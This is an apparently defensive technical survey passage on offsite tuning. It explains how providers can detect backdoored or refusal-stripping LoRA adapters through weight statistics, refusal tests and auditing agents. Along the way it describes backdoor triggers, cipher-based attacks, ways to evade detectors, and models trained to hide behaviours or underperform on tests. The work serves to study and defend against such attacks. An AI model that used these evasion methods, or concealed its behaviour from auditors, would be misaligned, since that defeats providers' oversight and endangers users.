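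Tian and colleagues found the buffer method's protection weaker when they compared their own defence with it and four others on entirely harmful data. Their defence had an average attack success rate of 23%. The best of the other five was 24 points higher, so the buffer method's rate must have been at least 47%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier single-digit results, because Tian and colleagues used different models, tested only malicious code and were promoting a competing method. Still, the single-digit results may not hold everywhere.

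Offsite tuning already resembles this arrangement, because the adapter trains beside one set of weights and runs beside another. A provider could in principle build the buffer into the emulator only. The user's adapter would then train beside an emulator that complies with harmful requests, but run inside a full model whose middle layers still refuse them. This is an inference, since Ham and colleagues worked with complete models of 4 to 13 billion weights on a hosted service. There are also several reasons to doubt that it would solve the provider's problem.

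One is that the buffer has to be a thorough jailbreak. The researchers trained it on different numbers of harmful examples and measured both how harmful it made the model and how well the full method then worked:

| Harmful examples used to train the buffer | Harmful answers with the buffer attached, % | Harmful answers after the full method, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.8 | 20.8 |
| 500 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
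| 1,000 | 89.0 | 10.3 |
| 5,000 | 88.2 | 8.4 |

A mild jailbreak gave much less protection, so the provider can't compromise by releasing an emulator that complies only occasionally. For the same reason, an emulator that stopped refusing because compression damaged it may not work as a buffer. The method depends on the model already predicting harmful answers well, and a badly damaged emulator would predict them poorly, so its adapter might still learn a lot from harmful data.

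Releasing an emulator with the buffer built in would also put the buffer on the customer's machine. Ham and colleagues warn that the buffer could be misused and should stay under the provider's secure control.

A malicious user could also get around the scheme. They have all the emulator's weights, so they could train it to refuse again, using ordinary pairs of harmful requests and refusals, and then train the adapter to overcome those refusals. The adapter might not overcome the full model's refusals, because these might work differently from the restored ones, but the provider could not prevent the attempt. A compliant emulator would therefore mainly protect against users who follow the protocol and have harmful text in their data.

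Refusals in the emulator have much the same limitation. They stop a casual user from getting harmful answers, but they hardly slow down a determined one, because fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove them. Against a determined user, the emulator's knowledge matters far more than its refusals.

That suggests combining the designs. An emulator that complied with every request but lacked hazardous knowledge would be less dangerous to release, and harmful training would still have few refusals to remove. Filtering could keep out the hazardous knowledge without making the emulator less willing to comply. Nobody appears to have built such an emulator. It would protect only against harms that need specialist knowledge, and harmful examples in the user's data could teach it some of what the filter had kept out.

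There is a reasonable case for leaving refusals out of an emulator that is no more capable than models anyone can download, because releasing it adds little danger and the full model may be better protected. Leaving them out is riskier for a provider with a strong emulator. That provider would do better to keep the refusals and assume that any adapter it gets back may have learned to defeat them.

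## Screening a submitted adapter by its weights

Before running a returned adapter, the provider can examine how training changed its weights. This takes little computing power and doesn't depend on choosing the right test prompts. Not needing the right prompts matters most for backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. A provider could send thousands of harmful requests to the plug-in model and get normal refusals because none contained the trigger, even though the training that installed the backdoor changed the adapter's weights.

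The detectors described here were developed for LoRA adapters that people share on public sites such as Hugging Face. Like the provider in offsite tuning, someone who downloads one of these adapters has the adapter and the original model but not the training data.

### Learning from examples of bad adapters

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a classifier to tell backdoored adapters from benign ones. They first built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. Most are for language models with up to 13 billion weights. A typical setting has 250 benign adapters and 250 backdoored ones, with a trigger in 5% of the training examples for each backdoored adapter. The team used 80% of the adapters to train the classifier and the rest to test it.

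The shapes of the LoRA matrices depend on the rank, so PEFTGuard first multiplies each pair to get the full weight change, ΔW = BA. It does this for the query and value matrices in every attention block and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, the stack holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses these numbers, and a small network then labels the adapter benign or backdoored.

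On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every type of attack it had seen in training. The tests closest to harmful fine-tuning used backdoors that made a general assistant produce toxic text, and PEFTGuard made no errors on them. An older detector, which examines a model's internal response to chosen inputs, was right only 51% of the time on one of these tests, barely better than chance. PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

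It performed much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger in a news-sorting task: a fixed sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. They trained a classifier on each and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. In the other, a classifier trained on sentence structure identified 95% of adapters correctly when the trigger was biblical style.

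Part of the problem was the cutoff between "benign" and "backdoored". AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored adapter higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained on biblical-style attacks had an accuracy of 50% on sentence-structure attacks but an AUC of 0.85. Its scores therefore helped separate the two groups, but its cutoff was badly placed. Two changes together raised accuracy on the fourth kind of attack to 90–95%: training on the other three kinds at once, with a method that groups similar adapters together, and averaging the weights of three classifiers. All the adapters had learned the same news-sorting task, however, so only the attack was unfamiliar.

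A change in training method can also make the classifier fail. When Sun and colleagues trained it on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, the AUC was zero, meaning it ranked every benign adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters made no errors, although their backdoors worked only about 11% of the time. The classifier was apparently detecting traces of the training data, whether or not the backdoor worked. This helps it catch weak attacks, but also suggests that it might flag a benign adapter because its training data was unusual.

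The same study tested ways to repair a backdoored adapter that made Llama-2-7B label any film review containing a certain sentence as positive. The most successful, Fine-mixing, combines the backdoored weights with clean pretrained weights and then trains the result on clean examples.

| | Triggered reviews labelled as the attacker wanted, % | Accuracy on ordinary reviews, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 100.0 | 96.9 |
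| Further training on clean examples | 9.8 | 93.9 |
| Preference training on triggered examples | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2 | 96.1 |

The corresponding rate without an attack was 4.6%, so Fine-mixing removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The preference training removed the rest, but it hurt the model's performance on ordinary tasks and needed examples containing the trigger, which a provider wouldn't normally know.

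Fine-mixing suits offsite tuning in one respect, because the provider still has the clean outer layers. But the repair also used 2,500 clean reviews of each kind, so the provider would have to find a public substitute for the user's data or ask the user for a sample. The experiment removed a trigger from a model that sorts reviews, so it doesn't show that mixing would restore lost refusals.

### Five statistics for each matrix

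It is hard to explain the decisions of a classifier that takes in a billion numbers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers with known meanings. These are five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, the 21st.

Most of the statistics depend on a matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which are the strengths of the simple patterns that ScaleOT's rank compression also uses. A LoRA change of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero. The five statistics are:

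- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, √(Σσⱼ²), known as the Frobenius norm
- the share of the strongest pattern, σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the spectral entropy, which measures how evenly strength is spread across the patterns
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

To find the entropy, the detector divides each singular value by their total, which gives shares πⱼ that add up to 1. It then calculates:

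H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ

Suppose two changes each have four singular values adding up to 20. In the even change, all four are 5, so each share is 0.25 and H = ln 4, or about 1.39. In the concentrated change, they are 17, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and H is about 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 = 0.59. Raising e to the power of H gives an effective number of patterns, which is 4 for the even change and about 1.8 for the concentrated one.

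Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to have low entropy. Many backdoors teach a model a single rule, such as giving a fixed reply whenever a rare word appears. One strong pattern might be enough to store that rule, while an adapter that has learned to answer varied questions might need many patterns.

The detector puts the 20 statistics on a common scale and combines them by logistic regression:

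score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of 20 scaled statistics, w holds their weights, and b shifts the result. The score runs from 0 to 1. The team fitted w and b on labelled adapters and chose the cutoff on a separate part of the same collection. If every backdoored adapter in that part scored higher than every benign one, they put the cutoff a quarter of the way up the gap between the two groups.

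For each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), they prepared the detector with 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. They then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, and it made no errors with any of the models.

The test was easier than real screening would be. The backdoors used only two triggers, the rare word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both also appeared in the preparation set. The benign test adapters were trained on four tasks that were also in that set. The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar attacks, which PEFTGuard also did almost perfectly.

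No single statistic did well in every model. Kurtosis was best in Llama, with an average AUC of 0.98, but the share of the strongest pattern was slightly better in Qwen, and entropy was best in Gemma. A provider would therefore have to refit the detector for each model family, using a labelled set of adapters for that family.

### Screening by the size of the change

Lelle (May 2026) reported an even simpler test in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoor made the filter pass any hijacking attempt that began with a certain phrase. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the backdoor worked every time, and the filter's accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% with or without the backdoor.

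Lelle measured how much the adapter changes each of the 196 matrices it covers:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

The numerator is the Frobenius norm, so the ratio is the typical change to a single weight in that matrix. The test statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which is large when training changes some matrices much more than others. An ordinary processor can compute it in less than a second. All 30 backdoored adapters in the main comparison scored higher than all 4 clean ones.

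However, the lowest backdoored score (1.062 × 10⁻⁴) was only about 1% higher than the highest clean score (1.052 × 10⁻⁴). This gap is about a third of the range of the four clean scores.

The test also failed on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the AUC fell from 1 to about 0.65 with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. Retraining an adapter with a different random seed changed the statistic more than poisoning the data did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC of about 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic was almost useless, but the average size of the change separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones.

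Even on the same model, the cutoff depended on the LoRA rank. The cutoff for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A provider can easily avoid this error because it knows the rank. The failure at 7 billion weights is more serious because a commercial model would probably be larger.

Lelle also disputes the idea behind the spectral detector. In the 1.5B adapters, statistics based on the strongest patterns had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle concludes that backdoors increase the size of changes across many matrices without concentrating them in a few patterns. That conclusion seems too strong, because average entropy in the feed-forward blocks had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in backdoored adapters, as the spectral account predicts. The two studies also used different backdoors. A fixed reply to a rare word may need only one strong pattern,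 while reversing a judgement about many different prompts may need more.

There is also disagreement about which weights a detector should examine. Lelle also ran a backdoored adapter while replacing some of its internal activations with those from a clean one, a few layers at a time. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing the output of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. The experiment compares only one pair of adapters, but it suggests that a detector could miss important changes if it examines only attention matrices, as the spectral detector does and as PEFTGuard did in its tests. The adapters in the original form of offsite tuning include whole feed-forward blocks, so a provider should examine those as well.

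Because the weight test was unreliable across models, Lelle trusts a behavioural detector more. The detector puts 21 phrases in front of hijacking attempts and records how often each phrase makes the filter pass them. An adapter is suspicious if the average rate is high or if one phrase works far better than the rest. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector caught all 30 backdoored adapters, even if the trigger itself was not among them. When none resembled it, each of the two measures missed 4 or 5 of the 30. The same cutoffs worked on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, although each check included only one clean adapter.

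### How many alarms would be real

The spectral detector made no errors on 50 benign adapters for one model family, but at 95% confidence its false-alarm rate there could still be as high as about 5.8%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on 50 adapters is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.058.

The consequences depend on how many submitted adapters are harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches every harmful one, screening 1,000 adapters would produce one correct alarm and up to 58 false ones. The figures below compare this upper limit with a much better detector. They are calculated from an assumed share of harmful adapters, because the true share is unknown.

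| Harmful adapters per 1,000 | False alarms at a 5.8% rate | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms at a 0.1% rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 2% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 57 | 15% | 1 | 91% |
| 50 | 55 | 48% | 1 | 98% |

A provider would have to test about 3,000 benign adapters without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%. Combining the tests from the spectral detector's three model families gives 150 benign adapters and an upper limit of about 2% on the false-alarm rate. At that limit, there would be 20 false alarms for each real case. But combining the tests treats three separately fitted detectors as one.

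The evidence for the norm test is weaker still, because Lelle set the cutoff just high enough for the four clean adapters to pass, so they can't also be used to test it. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest of the five and setting off a false alarm.

PEFTGuard's results on unfamiliar attacks support the same conclusion. It was 90–95% accurate on equal numbers of good and bad adapters, so its false-alarm and miss rates average 5–10%. If the two rates are equal, a provider with one harmful adapter in 1,000 would see roughly 50 to 100 false alarms for each harmful adapter it caught.

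All of these estimates assume that future adapters will resemble the ones in the tests. A hospital's adapter, trained on clinical notes, may look very different from one trained on school maths or public question sets, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher than 6%. The detector could also miss harmful adapters. It caught all 50 backdoored adapters, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be nearly 6%, even for the two triggers in the test.

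A high false-alarm rate would make it unreasonable to reject adapters automatically, but a provider could still use the detector to decide which ones to test more thoroughly. It could run a short test on every plug-in model and a much longer one on the 59 or so that the detector flagged, so its reviewers would concentrate on about 6% of the submissions. The others would still need the short test, since a low score is not evidence that an adapter is safe.

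### Comparing weights without labelled examples

All the detectors so far need examples of good adapters, and the first two also need examples of bad ones. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses an unsupervised method that needs no labeled adapters. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the singular directions of the difference, and checks how strongly different prompts activate them. In one backdoored model, a direction from an attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

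This method requires running the model as well as reading the weights. The weights determine what to measure, so the provider doesn't have to guess the trigger beforehand. If live requests suddenly activate a direction that ordinary prompts never activate, the provider can inspect those requests.

The experiments are also more relevant to the safety question here than a filter for film reviews or news, because the backdoored models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Some of these models had LoRA adapters and others were fully retrained. The fully retrained models are the better comparison for the original form of offsite tuning.

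The direction in the example was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a provider that examined only the largest singular value would have missed it.

Ideally, a provider could describe a weight change in words. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did a limited version of this with Llama-3.2-3B. They took the strongest pattern in the layer-21 output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. Their backdoors produced the word "HACKED", so they looked for forms of that word in the lists. None appeared for benign adapters. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the word appeared at an average position of 4.75, but at 1% it was almost always missing.

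If an adapter contains a strong backdoor with a fixed reply, a reviewer might be able to read that reply from the weights. An adapter that removes refusals has no single reply to find. Its strongest patterns might promote words that often begin a helpful answer, but so might those of a benign adapter trained to make the model more helpful.

### What carries over to offsite tuning

The three trained or calibrated detectors were tested on backdoors, and an adapter that openly removes refusals may look quite different. It doesn't have to store a trigger or hide its harmful behaviour when the trigger is absent, and the change can be small. A low score from a backdoor detector is therefore weak evidence that refusals are intact. An open loss of refusals is easier to find by running the plug-in model, because any harmful request can reveal it.

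A provider could train a detector on harmless and harmful adapters that it makes itself, after checking which ones remove refusals in the full model. PEFTGuard's results suggest that a few hundred adapters might be enough for the detector to recognise familiar kinds of training. The provider should train these adapters on the emulator it releases, because a detector trained only on adapters made with the full model might misclassify adjustments to the emulator's peculiarities as tampering.

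The model owner would have to repeat this work for each release. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever its input dimensions change, and Lelle's results show that even a simple cutoff may not work for another model in the same family.

Whole retrained layers differ from LoRA matrices, but they are not too large to screen. The adapter for GPT2-XL has 123 million weights, far fewer than the roughly one billion numbers that PEFTGuard processes for Llama-2-7B. The statistics are harder to transfer. A rank-16 LoRA change has 16 singular values, while an unrestricted change to a matrix can have more than a thousand. Its entropy would be on a different scale, and small random changes across the whole matrix could hide a strong pattern. The formulas still apply, but the provider would have to learn which values are normal for retrained layers.

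How well the weights separate good adapters from bad ones also depends on the layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that a combined measure of this separation was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. If the same holds in offsite tuning, a provider may find a useful signal in the top adapter layers but little in the bottom ones. A malicious change in the bottom layers could therefore be harder to detect, even though those layers affect everything that reaches the middle of the model.

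Offsite tuning also has some advantages for screening. People who share adapters publicly choose their own rank, layers and training method, but a provider can specify all of these. In the original method, every user also starts from the same copies of the provider's outer layers, so honest adapters may differ less from one another. In Lelle's experiments, by contrast, the seed changed the random starting values of the LoRA matrices, along with the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. A dishonest user could ignore the recommended training method, but the provider would still have a clearer idea of what honest adapters look like.

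The provider can also use its knowledge of how its own model refuses. If r is the refusal direction in the model's activations, scaled to length 1, and ΔW is the change to a matrix whose output is added to those activations, the provider can calculate:

share = ‖rᵀΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖

The result is 1 if the whole change acts along the refusal direction and 0 if none of it does. For a random change in a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, it would be about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. A much higher share would be a reason to test the adapter's refusals closely. This suggestion is based on the geometry of refusals and has not been tested as a detector. The check could miss changes that stop the refusal signal from arising, and it might flag an honest user such as a poison-control centre.

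Any of these methods would have to work against users who know that the provider screens adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to their detector, and they describe resistance to adaptive attackers as an open problem. Sun and colleagues found that an attacker with a close copy of their classifier could sometimes evade it, though this usually weakened the backdoor. A provider therefore has good reason to keep its detector and reference adapters private, and not to tell users their adapters' scores.

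## Testing the merged model before it is served

Only the provider can run the full model with the user's adapter plugged in before the model goes into service. The provider can compare the model's answers with and without the user's changes, which measures the adapter's effect directly. It then doesn't have to predict whether refusals lost on the emulator will also be lost on the full model.

### A before-and-after comparison

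A basic test includes harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that it should answer, some of which sound dangerous. The provider sends all of them to the original model and to the plug-in model, with the same settings and the same judge, and counts how many requests of each kind each model refuses. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

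Suppose the original model refuses 470 of 500 harmful requests and the plug-in model refuses 455. Refusals have fallen by 3 percentage points, but another 500 requests might have given a different result. Because both models received the same requests, the provider can estimate this sampling error from the requests whose outcome changed. Say the plug-in model answered 22 requests that the original had refused, and refused 7 that the original had answered. With b = 22, c = 7 and n = 500:

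fall in refusals = (b − c) / n = 15 / 500 = 3.0 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √28.55 / 500 ≈ 1.07 points

The 95% range for the fall is 0.9 to 5.1 points (the fall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the provider had sent each model a different set of 500 requests and got the same totals, the range would have been −0.3 to 6.3 points, and chance would have remained a possible explanation.

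Suppose also that wrongful refusals fall from 30 to 24 out of 500 harmless requests, with 10 newly answered and 4 newly refused. The rate falls by 1.2 percentage points, with a range of −0.3 to 2.7, so the test shows no clear change.

A real change may still be too small to matter, so the provider should decide beforehand how large a fall in refusals it will accept. If the limit is 5 points, the range in the example extends just past it, so the provider can't approve the adapter yet. With 2,000 requests and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 2 to 4 points and the adapter would pass. Real test sets contain many similar requests, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the provider should also run the original model twice to see how many outcomes change without any adapter.

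### How much refusals move after honest tuning

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, ran this kind of comparison on 16 models they had fine-tuned on harmless data. They averaged refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and scored wrongful refusals separately. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16. Training on maths lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points.

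Training on code lowered Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.3 points but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. A provider therefore can't judge the risk from a user's description of the task and has to test every adapter. These LoRA adapters were trained on the full models, so the drops in offsite tuning could be larger or smaller.

The result of a safety test can depend on which harmful requests are used. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A provider could easily have passed the model if it tested only with HarmBench, or rejected it if it tested only with AdvBench.

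An estimate of sampling error can show whether a drop in refusals is real, but not whether it is unusual. To find that out, the provider can use the released emulator to train its own adapters on harmless data and measure how much each one lowers the refusal rate. A 3-point drop would not be unusual if most of these reference adapters caused a 5-point drop, although the provider might still decide not to serve a model with a 5-point drop.

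### Automated auditors that compare two models

A tester working from a fixed list of requests can't follow up on a strange answer. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the auditor. It could read the training data, question the audited model before and after tuning, run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

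The team tested it on eight attacks and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models, auditing each one 20 times. They chose attacks that are hard to detect. Every training example looked harmless by itself, and several of the tuned models misbehaved only when a request contained a trigger or was written in a secret code.

With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An auditor that could only run the benchmark detected 19.4% at the same rate, and one that could only question the two models detected 1.4%. The last two results are the relevant ones for offsite tuning, because neither auditor saw any training data. Egler and colleagues didn't test an auditor with both tools but no training data, which would be the closest match to what a provider could do.

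The training data helped because the auditor could use it to work out what to ask. In one case, the auditor worked out a cipher from a few training examples, sent both models a harmful request in that cipher, and got a harmful answer from the tuned one. An offsite provider would have to guess that a cipher existed. But the low detection rates apply to disguised attacks, and the benchmark alone should expose an adapter that openly removes refusals.

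A few benign audits can substantially change the detection rates measured at a low false-alarm rate. Each set of tools had 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm, and those audits covered only five different models. At that rate, the auditor with all the tools detected 56.2% of attacks, but only 4.2% when it could not run code. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 60.1% with code and 59.5% without. Much of the apparent benefit of running code may therefore come from the scores of a few benign audits.

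An audit that read the training data and questioned the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider could afford to audit each adapter many times. A second auditor that reviewed ten earlier audits and investigated further detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. Both had access to the training data, so it isn't clear that repetition would help as much without it.

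### Auditors that need only the model

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors that never see the training data. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. Another language model investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

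The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its audits with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when given the best extra tool. This tool has the model continue many pieces of raw text without the usual chat format, which can bring out material from training that the model conceals in conversation. It worked best on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and then more thoroughly trained not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

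Every model in *AuditBench* had a behaviour to find, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate, which a provider would need when most adapters are harmless. None of the 14 behaviours was a general loss of refusals.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, make the tuned model describe its own behaviour. They gave nearly 600 copies of a model known habits, then trained one additional LoRA adapter that made each copy state its habit when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tune and ask the model what it has learned. An investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of audits on *AuditBench*, about the same as with the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

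The most relevant test used nine models that gave harmful answers only to requests in a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues asked each model a fixed list of questions and had another program reduce its answers to five guesses. A guess correctly described the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, although the adapter never mentioned the cipher. This suggests that a provider could sometimes detect a disguised attack without seeing the training data or knowing the cipher.

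That rate was measured without a limit on false alarms, so it can't be compared directly with the 56.2% from Egler and colleagues. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter often invents behaviours, especially ones it learned to describe in training. For example, with two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, it claimed this behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but it also did so in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. A provider could investigate such a claim, but it would be weak grounds for rejecting an adapter.

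The adapter is expensive to build, but it then works on many fine-tunes of the same model, which suits a provider of offsite tuning that expects to receive many. As with a weight-based detector, the examples used to build it should include adapters trained on the emulator.

### Reading the change from the model's activity

An auditor can also compare what happens inside the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

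δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

If tuning has made the model favour a topic everywhere, δ points towards that topic even on unrelated text. The team converted δ into related words, and also added it to the tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change. A language model given these results identified the broad purpose of the tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

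A malicious user could probably weaken this signal easily. When the researchers mixed the tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the investigator no longer reliably identified the purpose. For offsite tuning, the provider would also have to take a second reading after the top adapter layers. Activations at the middle of the model depend only on the layers below, so they can reveal changes only to the bottom adapter layers.

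*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token on general text before and after tuning, and lists the tokens that tuning made more likely. This comparison of outputs covers the whole adapter at once.

| Method | Needs training data? | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools (Egler and colleagues) | Yes | 56.2% | 1% |
| Benchmark only (Egler and colleagues) | No | 19.4% | 1% |
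| Questions only (Egler and colleagues) | No | 1.4% | 1% |
| Ordinary chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Continuing raw text (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No | 58.0% | Not measured |
| Self-description, cipher attacks (Shenoy and colleagues) | No | 57.8% | High, no overall rate |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | No | 91% | Not measured |

The success rates measure different things because Egler and colleagues had to distinguish attacks from benign tuning, while the others had to identify a change that was certain to be present. No method in the table has both a high success rate without access to the data and a low measured false-alarm rate.

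### Triggers, untested subjects and combinations

A fixed set of test requests will miss any backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in them. Egler and colleagues' auditor identified one trigger by reading the training data, which an offsite provider can't see.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods for finding a backdoor without access to the trigger or the training data. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and checked how highly each method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour. On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method they tried. Comparing output probabilities and comparing activations both failed when they trained the backdoored model to match the original on text without the trigger.

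The best weight-based method still ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other evasion techniques hid the backdoor from weight-based methods but left it visible in activations and outputs, and no single detection method resisted both kinds of evasion. A provider should therefore examine both the weights and the running model. The ranking also depends on knowing which word to look for, so a real reviewer would face a harder task than the scores reflect.

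Offsite tuning might make this evasion harder because the user can't run the full model. The user could train the adapter to match the emulator's normal behaviour on ordinary text, but some difference might reappear when the provider inserts the adapter into the full model. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some signs that looked like a backdoor also appeared in the controls, so those signs reflected what the model had read in training rather than what it would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of a related error, in which a method identifies a feature as new when tuning has only changed how the model represents it.

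Harm in a subject that the provider didn't test is easier to miss than a backdoor, because it can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. On prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, it justified decisions by sex, religion or similar traits 95.8% of the time, up from 66.7%, and its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The lending percentages are consistent with a test of 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance. The rise in discriminatory answers, from 16 to 23, is harder to attribute to chance.

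The original model was already poor at fair lending, and a general safety test would have missed both that weakness and the further decline. A provider should therefore ask what the adapter is for and add test requests about the harms of that field. The provider still needs the general requests, because a dishonest user could name the wrong field.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for changes that no test designer expected. A language model reads two models' answers and describes how they differ. This performed about as well as a more complicated method based on the models' internal features. The simpler method needs only the answers, so a provider could apply it to those it has already collected, but it can't describe a difference that never appears in them.

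An adapter that is harmless alone may become harmful when combined with another, so a provider that lets users combine adapters has to test the combinations.

### When an honest adapter fails

If honest tuning usually lowers refusals, most adapters that fail the test will come from honest users. Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, so a hospital that trained such an adapter would have seen nothing wrong with it.

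The provider should therefore use the test to judge the model and keep any judgement of the user separate. It can decline to serve the plug-in model without accusing anyone. A backdoor, a cipher, or a series of submissions that each come closer to passing would be stronger evidence of intent.

An honest user whose model fails the tests needs some explanation to fix it, but detailed results would help an attacker. As a compromise, the provider can report the general kind of failure, such as "answers requests about making weapons", and keep the test requests private. It can also limit how often a user may resubmit.

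Automated auditors make this harder because they also mistake honest tuning for an attack. The auditor in the study by Egler and colleagues often gave benign models high risk scores. It flagged one trained on facts about proteins and disease, misclassifying the facts as false medical information. A model trained on Kashmiri text did sometimes answer harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. The auditor had found a real weakness in that case, but users who trained such a model would still have been innocent.

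Some users, such as poison-control centres and security companies, tune a model to reduce wrongful refusals, and the harmless half of the test can confirm that the tuning achieved this. If they also need answers that the provider would normally withhold, the provider can verify who they are and agree on an exception before testing. The provider would then expect the model to change on the agreed subject and hold it to the usual standard everywhere else.

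For instance, a security company's adapter might pass even if the merged model answers many more questions about malware, but fail if the model also becomes willing to help with chemical weapons. The exception for malware should apply only to that company's service, since the same answers could be dangerous in a public chatbot.

### What companies say they check

The safety tests that OpenAI and Microsoft document for hosted fine-tuning would also work on a plug-in model. Apple's adapter toolkit and cloud hosts that accept uploaded LoRA files are closer to offsite tuning, but the OpenAI and Microsoft documents don't show what Apple or those hosts check.

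Passing a company's standard test may also be weak evidence that a model is safe when the attacker is careful. Egler and colleagues created all eight of their attack models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and report that the models evaded existing defences.

### A design that takes the test away

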